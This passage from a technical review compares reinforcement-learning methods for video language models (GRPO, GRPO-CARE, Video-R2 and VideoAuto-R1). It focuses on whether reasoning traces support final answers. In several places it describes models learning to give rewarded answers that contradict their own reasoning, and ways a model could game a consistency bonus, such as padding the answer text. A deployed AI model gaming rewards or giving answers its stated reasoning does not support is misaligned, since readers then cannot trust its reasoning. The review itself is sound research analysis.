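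The June results don't show the same pattern across levels. GRPO led SFT by 6.1 points at level 1, 6.9 at level 2 and only 4.0 at level 3. On the work-related questions in level 3, which are among the furthest from kitchen videos, GRPO scored 39.4% and SFT 38.4%. So the evidence that GRPO produces better answers is fairly strong, but the evidence that its advantage grows on unfamiliar material depends on the base model.

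### What the developers saw in the traces

During GRPO training in the March study, rewards rose but responses didn't get noticeably longer. The model was evidently not improving by writing more, so Chen and colleagues examined the content of its responses and its attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the frames as it generates text.

In the cases Chen and colleagues present, the GRPO model's attention covered the relevant parts of the video better than the SFT model's. On a level 3 question, for example, the GRPO model's attention spread across the whole video, while the SFT model's largely missed the middle. The SFT model also tended to fill in a template ("The person has already...") with details that did not match the footage. Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improves perception, and suggest that the words of the trace work as queries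 that help the model search the frames.

The GRPO model's reasoning was less impressive. On a level 2 question, it wrote much the same false steps as the SFT model but still gave the correct answer. In another case, it overlooked someone cutting the ends off leeks, and its answer didn't match its reasoning either. The developers blame this oversight partly on the small number of low-resolution frames.

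A level 3 question about golf, from the June study, shows all of this in one place. The person is at a driving range and wants to play golf. The options are to move the ball to the tee, put the club in the bag, hit the ball or move towards the golf balls. The final image shows a ball already on the tee, so the answer is to hit it. Chen and colleagues print the responses of four models:

| Model | What the trace says | Answer |
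|---|---|---|
| Base | There is a full ball dispenser, so the next step is to move towards the balls | Move towards the balls (wrong) |
| SFT | Someone is hitting a ball from a tee, so the next step is to fetch another | Move towards the balls (wrong) |
| GRPO | There is a full ball dispenser, so the next step is to move a ball to the tee | Hit the ball (right) |
| GRPO-CARE | The ball is on the tee and the person is ready to hit | Hit the ball (right) |

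The SFT model described someone hitting a ball, which never happens in the video. The GRPO model gave the right answer after arguing for a different one. Its attention map highlights the ball on the tee, although the model never mentions in its trace that the ball is there. It may therefore have based its answer on information missing from its written reasoning.

The attention evidence for this explanation consists of a handful of selected cases. Neither study measures attention across the whole test set or checks how often the maps favour SFT. The maps also don't establish that the highlighted region caused the answer. Testing that would require covering the ball and asking the model the same question again.

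The training data may explain the mismatches. Suppose a person has just rinsed a cloth, and either wringing it out or closing the tap would make sense next. If the person in the recording closed the tap, a model that reasons its way to wringing and gives that answer gets no reward. A model can instead earn the reward by ignoring its own reasoning and choosing an action it has learned is often marked correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy answers teach the model to skip logical inference in this way, but they did not test the idea by training on a cleaned set of questions.

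### The 57.9% consistency rate

In the June study, GPT-4.1 read each question, trace and answer, and gave a score of 1 if the trace supported the answer and 0 if not. Chen and colleagues report a consistency rate of 57.9% under plain GRPO. *Video-R2* later measured the same property, think-answer consistency, on 11 benchmarks.

GPT-4.1 seems reliable enough to judge consistency. Chen and colleagues had people label 50 responses it had called consistent and 50 it had called inconsistent, and found a correlation of 0.82 between the human labels and GPT-4.1's. With yes-or-no labels split about evenly, that means they agreed on roughly 91 of the 100. MINERVA's judge did much worse, but it had to rate things like perception, which are harder to assess from text.

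A trace can score 0 without supporting another option. According to the trace in one printed example, a cutting board is already on the drying rack and may be ready for washing. The model then answers that the next action is to put the board on the rack. The trace doesn't include a next action, so the judge marked it down for failing to support the answer.

According to the abstract of the June preprint, GRPO "often degrades" the coherence between reasoning and answers. Testing that claim requires a consistency rate from before GRPO training, but neither the preprint nor the 2026 version gives one for the base or SFT model. The preprint's figure of consistency rates covers only GRPO and GRPO-CARE, and its ablation table, which compares variants of the method, starts with GRPO. GRPO would have made consistency much worse if the base model's rate was 80%, but slightly better if it was 50%.

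The golf question does suggest a decline, because the base and SFT traces both support their answers. But it is a single example that the developers chose to illustrate the problem. The 2026 abstract makes a weaker claim, that GRPO often yields "logical incoherence", although the introduction still says that it "often sacrifices" coherence.

A study of still images provides some support for the stronger claim. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. They collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training and had GPT-5 judge their consistency. Inconsistency persisted throughout and often increased. SEED-Bench-R1 lacks this kind of comparison over time, though CORA's comparison starts from early training rather than the base model.

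The same experiments suggest that the 57.9% consistency rate on SEED-Bench-R1 is unusually low for GRPO. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was inconsistent in about 8% of responses on a test of visual perception and 16% on visual puzzles, compared with 42% on SEED-Bench-R1. The tasks and judges differ, so it is hard to say why.

The rate also doesn't measure how often a correct answer follows contradictory reasoning. Across all three levels, the GRPO model answered about 51% of the questions correctly. If the consistency rate covers the same questions, almost all of the 42% of responses that were inconsistent could be among the 49% with wrong answers. The golf question is one exception, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. Some mismatches do occur with wrong answers. On a question about cleaning a sink, the GRPO model's trace supported wringing out a cloth, but its answer was to rinse the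 cloth, and the correct answer was to close the tap.

Cao and colleagues did compare the accuracy of consistent and inconsistent responses, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their puzzles. Responses whose answers contradicted the trace were correct 78% of the time, compared with 75% for consistent ones, so inconsistency was not associated with lower accuracy on that test.

### How GRPO-CARE rewards agreement

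GRPO-CARE tries to make the trace lead to the answer without paying a judge model to read every response. It gives a bonus to correct responses whose traces make the correct answer easy to predict. Training on each question works as follows:

1. The model generates a group of responses, eight in these experiments, and each gets the usual rewards for accuracy and format.
2. An accuracy filter keeps the responses whose accuracy reward is at least the group average, with a minimum of 0.1. When answers are simply right or wrong, this keeps the right ones.
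3. A second copy of the model, the reference model, receives the video, the question and the trace. The program records the probability that this copy gives to each token of the answer and takes the average.
4. The program clips this likelihood, so that anything above 0.95 counts as 0.95.
5. It averages the clipped likelihoods of the responses that passed the filter and subtracts 0.01. A response at or above this baseline gets a bonus of 0.5.

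In symbols, the likelihood for a trace *τ* and an answer *a* with |*a*| tokens is

$$p = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \pi_\phi(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i})$$

where *x* is the video and question, and π with the subscript φ stands for the reference model's probabilities.

The reference model starts as an exact copy of the model being trained. Every ten training steps, its weights become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the current model's. After 1,500 steps, or 150 updates, the starting weights would still make up about 47% of the mixture. The updates are slow because a model judging its own latest traces may simply confirm its own habits, while a frozen copy doesn't learn anything about the task. The accuracy results support this compromise. At level 1, Chen and colleagues got 57.0% with the slowly updated reference, 52.7% with the current model in its place and 51.6% with a frozen copy.

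Suppose three responses to a question are correct, with likelihoods of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60. Clipping lowers the first to 0.95. The average is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60)/3, or about 0.817, and the baseline is 0.807. Excluding the format reward, the first two responses each get 1.5 with the bonus, and the third stays at 1.

If the group also includes one wrong response with a reward of 0, the average reward is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The correct response with the unconvincing trace has the advantage of 0, so training neither reinforces nor penalizes it. Under plain GRPO, all three correct responses would have had an advantage of +0.58.

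The third response would still be reinforced on a harder question. If five of the eight responses are wrong and the other three are unchanged, its advantage is +0.76, compared with +1.29 under plain GRPO. If all the responses are correct, plain GRPO provides no training signal, but the bonus still separates the convincing traces from the rest.

Clipping matters more when all the traces are good. With likelihoods of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.95, the baseline without clipping would be about 0.957, and the third response would miss the bonus because of a trivial difference. With clipping, all three likelihoods count as 0.95, so all three responses get the bonus.

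The likelihood is an imperfect measure of how well a trace supports an answer. The reference model also receives the video, so it may assign the answer a high likelihood regardless of the trace. Comparing responses within a group helps, because they share the same video and question. But the baseline is relative, so three traces with likelihoods of 0.30 would all get the bonus.

Because the printed formula averages over tokens, a model could earn the bonus by writing out its answer in full. If the reference model gives the letter C a probability of 0.60, the answer "C" scores 0.60, but "C. hit ball with club" could score about 0.93, because the words after the letter are almost certain once the letter is fixed. The printed responses include both styles.

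### Separating the penalty from the bonus

GRPO-CARE also removes standard GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference version, known as the KL penalty after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of changing the penalty or the reward:

| Method | Change from plain GRPO | Level 3 accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
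|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| KL-EMA | Penalty uses the slowly updated reference | 49.4 | 60.0 |
| KL-EMA-HA | As above, but only for high-accuracy responses | 49.2 | 61.7 |
| SepKL-EMA-HA | As above, with separate penalties for trace and answer | 47.5 | 76.8 |
| NoKL | No penalty | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| DenseCons | No penalty; bonus proportional to the likelihood | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| RefGen | No penalty; bonus if the reference model reaches the right answer from the trace | 49.4 | 86.4 |
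| GRPO-CARE | No penalty; bonus for beating the group baseline | 53.4 | 82.4 |

Removing the penalty raised consistency by 12.1 points without any reward for consistency, about half of GRPO-CARE's total gain of 24.5. It also accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 points that GRPO-CARE gained in level 3 accuracy. The bonus then added another 12.4 points of consistency and 2.1 of accuracy. The bonus's benefit for consistency is much clearer than its benefit for level 3 accuracy, which is uncertain because 2.1 points is 28 answers out of 1,321 and the table doesn't include repeated runs.

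Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty restrains the trace more than the answer because the trace is much longer. Rewriting a hundred tokens of reasoning so that they lead to a different answer adds much more to the penalty than changing the one letter of the answer itself. Training can therefore change the answer while leaving the trace close to what the base model would have written. The golf responses fit this account, as the base and GRPO traces describe the scene in almost the same words before they diverge.

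The SepKL-EMA-HA result is the best evidence for it. This variant keeps a penalty but calculates it separately for the trace and the answer, so the length of the trace no longer dominates. Consistency rose from 61.7% to 76.8% with that one change, while accuracy at level 3 fell from 49.2% to 47.5%.

Much of the inconsistency behind plain GRPO's 57.9% came from combining the answer-only reward with the penalty, since the NoKL model had the same reward without the penalty and reached 70.0%. If the penalty holds traces near their starting point, it might also help explain why Huang and colleagues found so little change in the reasoning of Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1, though nobody has tested those models without it.

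RefGen had the highest consistency but was less accurate than NoKL at every level. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to noise, because RefGen depends on an answer randomly sampled from the reference model. With four options, a useless trace will sometimes get the bonus by luck. A method that increases agreement between traces and answers doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

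GRPO-CARE's accuracy depends on its settings. Chen and colleagues report that at level 1 it scored 57.0% with the chosen settings, 54.0% without clipping, and 50.5% with a margin of 0.1 below the group average instead of 0.01. The last two scores are lower than the 55.4% that came from simply removing the penalty. The chosen settings scored best on the same level 1 questions used in the main results, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. However, GRPO-CARE also beat plain GRPO with two other base models. At level 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 53.8% with Qwen2-VL-7B and from 35.4% to 43.5% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

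### Consistent traces can still be false

The SFT model's golf trace is consistent because its answer, fetching another ball, would be a reasonable next step if someone had just hit one. But nobody had hit a ball. GPT-4.1 could not detect this error because it had no access to the video and was instructed to ignore whether the answer was correct.

The bonus in GRPO-CARE has a similar weakness. It requires a correct answer, so it would not reward the SFT model's golf response. But the invented kettle in the cooking trace would not prevent the bonus, because the reference model would assign "stirs" a high probability with or without the kettle.

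The published figures imply that much of the consistent reasoning is wrong. Across the three levels, GRPO-CARE answered about 56% of questions correctly. If 82.4% of the responses to those questions were consistent, at least 26% of all responses combined a wrong answer with a trace that supported it. Unless the answer key is wrong, each of those traces contains a false step or a bad inference, or leaves out something decisive. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern on their image puzzles. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a consistency reward, 96% of its responses were consistent, but nearly a quarter of those had the wrong answer.

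There is still reason to expect the steps to improve somewhat, because an answer reward can better correct false steps when the answer follows from the trace. Under GRPO-CARE, a trace that says the ball still has to go onto the tee will tend to miss the bonus even when the answer is right. This pushes the model to correct claims that decide the answer, but not incidental details like the kettle.

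A model could also raise its consistency by settling on an answer first and then writing a trace to match. The GRPO-CARE response to the golf question may be an example. It notes that the ball is on the tee, which is true and relevant, but then says only that the answer is straightforward, without explaining why hitting the ball comes next. A consistency score doesn't show whether a trace produced the answer or merely agrees with it.

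Tests on text offer a little indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues gave the models GSM8k, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems without multiple-choice answers. The base model got 72.1% right. After training only on questions about videos, the GRPO model got 74.1% and the GRPO-CARE model 81.6%. Better perception seems unlikely to have caused that gain, so the reasoning may have improved. But the scores still measure only answers, and they don't include the NoKL model, so the gain might come from removing the KL penalty rather than from rewarding consistency.

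## Whether reasoning and answer agree after each training stage: Video-R2

The SEED-Bench-R1 studies lack a consistency rate from before GRPO. *Video-R2*, from researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and two other universities, reports one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in stages and scored it on 11 benchmarks after each stage. GRPO made the model much less consistent than it had been after SFT, though it was still far more consistent than the base model had been when prompted to reason.

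### What the two scores measure

Think-Answer Consistency (TAC) compares the conclusion of the trace with the final answer. A judge model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads the trace and extracts the last option it explicitly settles on. It then extracts the option from the final answer. If the two match, the response is consistent. Only correctly answered questions count:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{correct answers whose trace concludes the same answer}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

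The developers calculate TAC only on correct answers, because a model whose reasoning and answer agree on a wrong option would otherwise look better than it is. A match therefore means that the trace also reached the correct option, but TAC doesn't check the steps along the way.

The Video-R2 paper opens with a video about payments and the question of how many transactions Visa has in a day. Video-R1 and VideoChat-R1 both conclude option A in their traces but then answer E. The paper's own model, also called Video-R2, finds a figure of 23,666 transactions per second on screen at 1:45 and converts it to a daily total of about 2 billion.

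In an even odder case, the question is what the player in a video game clip sees on leaving a building, and the correct answer is smoke. Video-R1's trace reaches the conclusion "his teammates" on the grounds that players in such games usually meet their teammates. VideoRFT's trace includes the claim that no smoke is visible and reaches the same conclusion. Both models then answer "smoke". Both responses count against TAC despite their correct answers.

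The second measure is the Video Attention Score (VAS). The judge reads the trace and rates, from 0 to 10, how much it appears to rely on concrete things seen in the video. The judge has no access to the footage and is told to ignore whether the trace's statements are true. Despite its name, the score isn't calculated from the model's attention.

One example question asked for the hair colour of a boy playing a guitar. Video-R1's output was an argument that golden hair suits a carefree young boy, and it scored 1 out of 10. Video-R2's output, which scored 9, described a blond boy in a black T-shirt sitting on a bench at 0:50. These scores seem fair, but a low score doesn't always mean that the description is false. For a question about a doctor's consultation, VideoRFT's output described baby turtles on a beach. It scored 0 because the turtles have nothing to do with the question, but they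 are probably in the video, since Video-R2's trace mentions them too. By contrast, the kettle sentence would probably raise the cooking trace's score, since it names an object, its position and what it is doing.

VAS therefore measures how visual a trace sounds rather than whether it is grounded in the video. The developers tested the score's stability by repeating the ratings with another Qwen3 model and found an average correlation of 0.71. Neither judge saw the videos, so their agreement doesn't make the score a better test of whether a trace describes the video accurately.

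### Consistency at each stage

Video-R2 used 10,467 questions for SFT and 4,804 harder ones for GRPO. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the SFT traces. It was given the video, the question and the correct answer, and told to write a natural monologue that cites timestamps and leads to that answer. Traces whose conclusion didn't match the correct answer were then discarded.

Five of the 11 benchmarks test general video understanding and six focus on reasoning. The table gives averages over all 11. Its last column is accuracy multiplied by TAC, which estimates how often the model gave a right answer and a trace that agreed with it. The estimate is approximate because it multiplies averages.

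| Training | Accuracy (%) | TAC (%) | Right answer and agreeing trace (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 47.3 | 55.5 | 26 |
| SFT | 48.9 | 96.8 | 47 |
| SFT + GRPO | 52.3 | 76.8 | 40 |
| SFT + GRPO + temporal reward | 52.7 | 77.5 | 41 |
| SFT + GRPO + temporal reward + consistency gate | 53.0 | 81.6 | 43 |

GRPO raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered TAC by 20. Correct answers that agreed with their trace fell from about 47% of questions to 40%, while correct answers whose trace pointed to a different answer rose from about 2% to 12%. The net gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from answers that the traces did not support.

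The developers' explanation is that GRPO rewarded only the final answer, so the model learned shortcuts to it. Cao and colleagues' results on still images fit this explanation. When a model's trace and answer disagreed after GRPO, the answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion. Video-R2's training also kept the KL penalty. Removing that penalty had raised consistency on SEED-Bench-R1, but Video-R2's developers don't report a run without it.

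After SFT and GRPO, however, TAC was still 21 points higher than the prompted base model's. SFT accounts for that whole improvement, and the group didn't apply GRPO directly to the base model. VideoChat-R1, which had no SFT on written traces, had a TAC of 76.8% on the same benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for the base model. This is weak evidence because its training data and prompt were different, but reinforcement learning may well raise consistency in a model that starts out with little of it.

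Both starting points are also slightly unusual because the base model had no training in this style of reasoning, and some of its traces may have stopped without choosing an option. The judge's instructions for multiple-choice traces require a letter and don't cover missing conclusions, so some of the base model's apparent contradictions may be unfinished traces.

The SFT model's 96.8% agreement is less impressive because the model was trained on traces that always agreed with the answer. Gemini had also been given each answer before it wrote the trace, so the SFT model may have learned to justify answers rather than work them out.

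SFT sometimes gives more accurate answers than GRPO. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an image supports a message such as "Do not smoke". SFT on written reasoning gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images) of 75.1%, compared with 69.2% for GRPO. The SFT model's reasoning also became more consistent with its decisions. Lee and colleagues suspect that GRPO reinforced the base model's tendency to call most images persuasive.

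### What happens when wrong answers count

TAC misses contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer when the answer is wrong. In one example, the question is why a Woking player in a football clip gets a yellow card, and the correct answer is that he knocks over an opponent. VideoRFT's trace concludes that he dived, but its final answer is that he knocked someone over. TAC counts this contradiction. Video-R1's trace correctly concludes that he knocked over an opponent, but its final answer is that he wasted time, so TAC does not count the contradiction.

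The developers also calculated TAC-All, which includes every question. They tested the other models under the same conditions as Video-R2, with up to 128 frames per video:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | TAC (%) | TAC-All (%) | VAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 51.0 | 73.6 | 80.4 | 45.9 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 50.3 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 48.9 |
| VideoRFT | 51.3 | 79.5 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Video-R2 | 53.0 | 81.6 | 86.5 | 69.4 |

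All four models look more consistent when wrong answers are included. On SciVideoBench, a reasoning benchmark, Video-R1 answered 26.8% of the questions correctly, and 62.7% of those answers agreed with the trace. Across all questions, 81.9% of answers agreed, so the rate among wrong answers must have been about 89%. This makes sense because a model that follows a wrong trace gives a wrong answer, which TAC excludes. TAC counts a response with a wrong trace only if the answer departs from that trace.

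Looking only at correct answers can also hide problems. Cao and colleagues sorted a GRPO-trained model's responses to MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, by correctness and consistency. Of the correct responses, 86% were consistent, compared with only 39% of all responses. Many of the other 61% were probably unfinished, since only 16% of responses with an extractable conclusion and answer were inconsistent.

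The paper reports TAC-All only for finished models, so we can't see how it changed between SFT and GRPO. Part of the fall in TAC might come from a change in which questions it counts, because the model answered more questions correctly after GRPO. The added questions may be hard ones on which its traces tend to be wrong.

Additional correct answers that contradict their traces can't explain the whole drop in TAC. Out of every 100 questions, the SFT model answered about 49 correctly, 47 of them with an agreeing trace. If GRPO had preserved those 47 and every additional correct answer had contradicted its trace, TAC would have been 47 out of 52, or about 90%. It was actually 76.8%, so the model must have lost either the correct answer or the agreement on at least 7 of the 47 questions.

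### The fall in VAS is probably a misprint

According to the paper, GRPO also made the traces much less visual, with VAS falling from 69.7 to 61.5. But the same table gives the GRPO model 75.8 on the five general benchmarks and 61.5 on the six reasoning benchmarks. The average over all 11 should be

$$\frac{5 \times 75.8 + 6 \times 61.5}{11} \approx 68.0$$

The other rows of the table average correctly in this way. Most likely, someone copied the reasoning score into the overall column, and the text repeated it. If so, the fall was only 1.7 points. The error could instead be in one of the two subgroup scores, but then the overall score would match the reasoning score only by coincidence.

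The correction also shrinks the temporal reward's effect on VAS from the 8.4-point gain the developers report (61.5 to 69.9) to 1.9 points (68.0 to 69.9). GRPO evidently changed how often the traces' conclusions matched the answers far more than it changed how visual the traces sounded.

### Rewarding accurate timestamps

To improve the traces, the developers added a Temporal Alignment Reward, which compares a trace with the reference trace that Gemini wrote for the same question. It works as follows:

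1. A language model extracts the timestamped claims from both traces, each consisting of a time and a short description.
2. Two claims can match if their times are at most two seconds apart and a text-similarity model scores their descriptions at 0.75 or higher. Each reference claim can match only once.
3. The score is the number of matched claims divided by the number of timestamped claims in the model's trace.
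4. A consistency gate sets the score to zero if the trace and the final answer disagree.

Suppose the reference trace for the cooking clip has the onion going into the pan at second 8 and the stirring at second 12. The model's trace has the onion going in at second 9, the stirring at second 12, and the cook turning off the heat at second 20. If the model's first two descriptions are similar enough to the reference's, two of its three claims match and the reward is 0.67. If the answer contradicts the trace, the reward is 0.

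Adding "A kettle is boiling on the back burner" to the trace would leave the reward at 0.67, because the sentence has no timestamp. Adding a timestamped event that did happen would lower the reward if the reference omits that event. The formula also favours cautious traces, since a trace can earn the full reward with a single timestamp that is likely to match.

The similarity threshold adds some noise to the reward. In one training example, the model had to count cartwheels by a performer holding a skipping rope. The cartwheels are at 0:16 and 0:25 in the reference and at 0:16 and 0:26 in the model's trace. The second pair describes the same cartwheel one second apart, but its similarity of 0.67 is too low to match, so the reward is 0.5 even though the model found both cartwheels.

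The total reward adds this score to the accuracy and format rewards, each worth up to 1. In another example, the question is what is written on a wooden spatula. In its trace, the model reads the text as "to it now" and concludes that the answer must be "COOK", but it then gives the correct answer, "ELITE". The gate withholds the temporal reward, but the response still earns 2 out of 3. A wrong answer with a consistent trace and perfect timestamps would also earn 2, because the gate checks only whether the trace and answer agree. Training can therefore still reinforce a contradictory response when the others in its group score lower.

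This may be why the method recovered only part of the lost consistency. The temporal reward without the gate raised TAC by 0.7 points, and the gate added another 4.1. The final TAC of 81.6% is still 15 points below the SFT model's. Some of the increase may be specific to the judge, because Qwen3-Next-80B both controlled the gate during training and measured TAC afterwards.

The temporal reward changed accuracy by only 0.4 points and the gate by 0.3, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The developers also chose the reward's settings by comparing accuracy on part of the general benchmarks, which slightly favours their method.

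### When more consistency means lower accuracy

In an appendix, the developers removed the gate and rewarded agreement between trace and answer even when the answer was wrong. TAC rose to 98.4%, but accuracy fell from 53.0% to 49.3%, close to the SFT model's 48.9%. On VideoMathQA, a test of mathematics in videos, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 20.0%.

The developers describe this as a trade-off between interpretability and performance. The lost accuracy, at least in net terms, consisted of right answers that the traces had not supported. Multiplying accuracy by TAC again shows that right answers with an agreeing trace rose from about 43% of questions to 49%, a higher share than at any stage in the earlier table. The final Video-R2 model is the better choice for someone who only wants answers, but someone who reads the trace to decide whether to trust an answer might prefer the more consistent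 model.

Experiments on images suggest that much of the trade-off comes from how training combines the rewards. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate how well a trace supports its answer, and used the classifier's output as a consistency reward. At first, they added this reward to the accuracy and format rewards, and GRPO normalized the total. Late in training, the responses in a group are often all correct or all incorrect, so only their consistency scores differ. Normalization then magnifies these differences, however small, and consistency dominates the update.

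Their alternative normalizes the task reward and the consistency reward separately and then adds the two advantages:

$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_i^{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_i^{\text{cons}} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}$$

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation within the group. The weight *α* was 1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and *β* was 0.5 for puzzles and mathematics and 0.05 for visual perception. When all the answers in a group are correct, the first term is zero and the second has at most half its usual influence.

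| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Puzzles: accuracy (%) | Puzzles: inconsistent (%) | Perception: accuracy (%) | Perception: inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 76.1 | 16.3 | 77.8 | 8.1 |
| Consistency reward added to the total | 75.3 | 0.6 | 76.1 | 1.2 |
| Consistency reward normalized separately | 76.6 | 3.4 | 78.2 | 7.4 |

Separate normalization achieved most of the possible consistency on puzzles without lowering accuracy. On perception, it kept the accuracy but barely reduced inconsistency, as expected with such a small weight. The method was less reliable with smaller models. On MathVision, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL lost 3.7 points of accuracy and became more inconsistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write too little meaningful reasoning for the reward to be effective.

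Video-R2's stronger reward gave credit when the reasoning and answer agreed, even when the answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues' GRPO-CARE bonus, which goes only to correct answers, had raised both accuracy and consistency.

### Accuracy compared with the base model

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.9% when it answered without writing any reasoning, higher than three models trained from it: Video-R1, VideoChat-R1 and VideoRFT, which scored between 50.3% and 51.3%. The three fell behind on the general benchmarks, where they averaged between 63.8% and 65.6% and the base model averaged 67.5%. On the reasoning benchmarks, they roughly matched or slightly beat the base model.

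Prompting the base model to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points, to 47.3%. Most of the accuracy Video-R2 gained from SFT and GRPO therefore made up for this loss.

The final Video-R2 model beat direct answering by 1.1 points, but the advantage comes from one benchmark, SciVideoBench, where the base model scored 16.4% and Video-R2 scored 28.4%. On the other ten benchmarks, both models average 55.5%. The base model's SciVideoBench score is low even compared with that of LLaVA-OneVision, an older open model that scored 18.8% there but did much worse than the base model on most other tests.

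These comparisons are between a trained model that reasons and an untrained one that doesn't, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of writing a trace. Liu and colleagues separated them by having the same trained model answer both before and after reasoning.

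## Answering directly compared with reasoning first: VideoAuto-R1 and concise reasoning

Before training their own model, Liu and colleagues at Meta, KAUST and Princeton tested three existing ones, Video-R1, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1. In January 2026 they reported how accurately each model answered the same questions when it followed its usual prompt and reasoned first, and when it answered with no explanation. The model and the video input stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the written reasoning or from the prompt that asks for it.

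### Which questions gain from reasoning

Each video could supply up to 256 frames and 16,000 tokens. VideoMME has 2,700 general questions about videos of many lengths. VideoMMMU has 900 questions that draw on instructional videos, such as physics lectures with derivations on a blackboard. Charades-STA asks for the start and end of a described action and scores the overlap with the true time span. The figures in brackets are the changes due to reasoning:

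| Model | Mode | Tokens per response | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | Direct | 10 | 66.0 | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| Video-R1 | Direct | 18 | 64.6 | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| | Reasoning | 386 | 64.3 (−0.3) | 52.4 (+1.0) | 34.9 (−7.1) |
| Time-R1 | Direct | 9 | 65.9 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| | Reasoning | 138 | 63.8 (−2.1) | 54.1 (+1.1) | 58.8 (+2.2) |
| VideoChat-R1 | Direct | 4 | 65.7 | 52.3 | 58.5 |
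| | Reasoning | 126 | 63.9 (−1.8) | 55.7 (+3.4) | 59.9 (+1.4) |

Reasoning lowered every model's accuracy on VideoMME. It also lowered every model's accuracy on LongVideoBench and MMVU, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. VideoMMMU was the only test on which all three models improved. On Charades-STA, reasoning slightly improved Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, both of which were trained with rewards for locating events. Video-R1, which had no such reward, was already 11 points below the base model when it answered directly, and reasoning lowered its score by another 7.

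Liu and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got right only after reasoning. These were typically mathematics or physics problems that had symbols in the question or options, came with a clear picture, and required several steps of deduction. The paper describes the pattern but doesn't count the cases.

In the paper's printed example, VideoChat-R1 gets the question wrong when it answers directly and right when it reasons first, but its reasoning contains two errors. A wind tunnel draws in air from a room, the pressure at the tunnel wall differs from the room's by 45 mm of water, and the task is to find the pressure at the nose of a model in the tunnel. Air that comes to rest at the nose returns to roughly the pressure of the room, so the answer is 101,350 pascals. VideoChat-R1's trace instead adds the 45 mm to atmospheric pressure, which is physically wrong, and converts the units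 with a factor about 60% too large. This gives 102,000 pascals, and VideoChat-R1 picks the nearest option, which is the correct one.

In the printed failures, however, reasoning first leads to the wrong answer. When VideoChat-R1 is asked directly about the last moves of a ballet, it correctly answers that the dancers kneel and lean back. When it reasons first, its trace ends the dance with a grand jeté, a leap that doesn't happen there, and its answer follows the trace. In another video, the trace correctly describes a girl in green appearing after shots of hands kneading clay, but then concludes that some other character must have come first. Only the ballet trace fits the usual explanation that long traces drift away from the footage, because the clay trace describes the footage correctly and then draws the wrong inference.

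The paper gives no error margins. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a repeat run would change little, but a different sample of questions could shift the averages. How much depends on how many questions switch between right and wrong. If 10% of VideoMME questions switch, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.2 points. If 20% switch, it is about 1.7. Video-R1's change of −0.3 is therefore no evidence of any effect on average accuracy, while the drops of 1.8 and 2.1 are probably real. On the smaller VideoMMMU, the same switching rates give margins of 2.1 and 2.9, so only VideoChat-R1's gain of 3.4 is convincing by itself.

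Few papers in this field report uncertainty. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) gives 95% intervals for its own model, including a gain of 4.8 ± 0.8 points on VideoMMMU. These intervals are probably too narrow. If each of the 900 questions counts once as right or wrong, a gain of 4.8 points has a margin of at least 1.4 points, even if no answer changes from right to wrong.

### What equal averages can hide

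It is tempting to conclude from the VideoMME scores that the traces do nothing, since removing them barely changes the accuracy. The averages can't show this. Take 100 questions, of which a model answers 60 correctly in either mode. They may be the same 60 questions both times, or the results may look like this:

| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering directly | 45 | 15 |
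| Wrong when answering directly | 15 | 25 |

Here reasoning corrected 15 of the 100 answers and made 15 correct ones wrong, so the average stayed at 60.

To find out which situation holds, a researcher needs to know which option the model chose on each question, both with and without reasoning. Recording only whether each answer was right would miss cases where a trace moves the model from one wrong option to another. The comparison also needs a control, because changing the prompt may flip some answers even without reasoning. Asking for direct answers with two different wordings would show how many such flips to expect. Liu and colleagues published only the averages for these three models.

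*Video-FLAIR* has some evidence that the gains and losses from more reasoning offset each other. Kulkarni and Fazli trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose between three response styles: direct, concise and deep. They then forced it to use the deep style for every question. On EMMA, a test of reasoning about images, this raised accuracy by 4 points on questions the model would have answered concisely and lowered it by 2 points on those it would have answered directly. On Video-Holmes, which asks models to connect clues across a video, it lowered accuracy by 6 points on questions the model would have answered concisely. Even the direct style allows a little reasoning, so these results don't show how the model performs with none.

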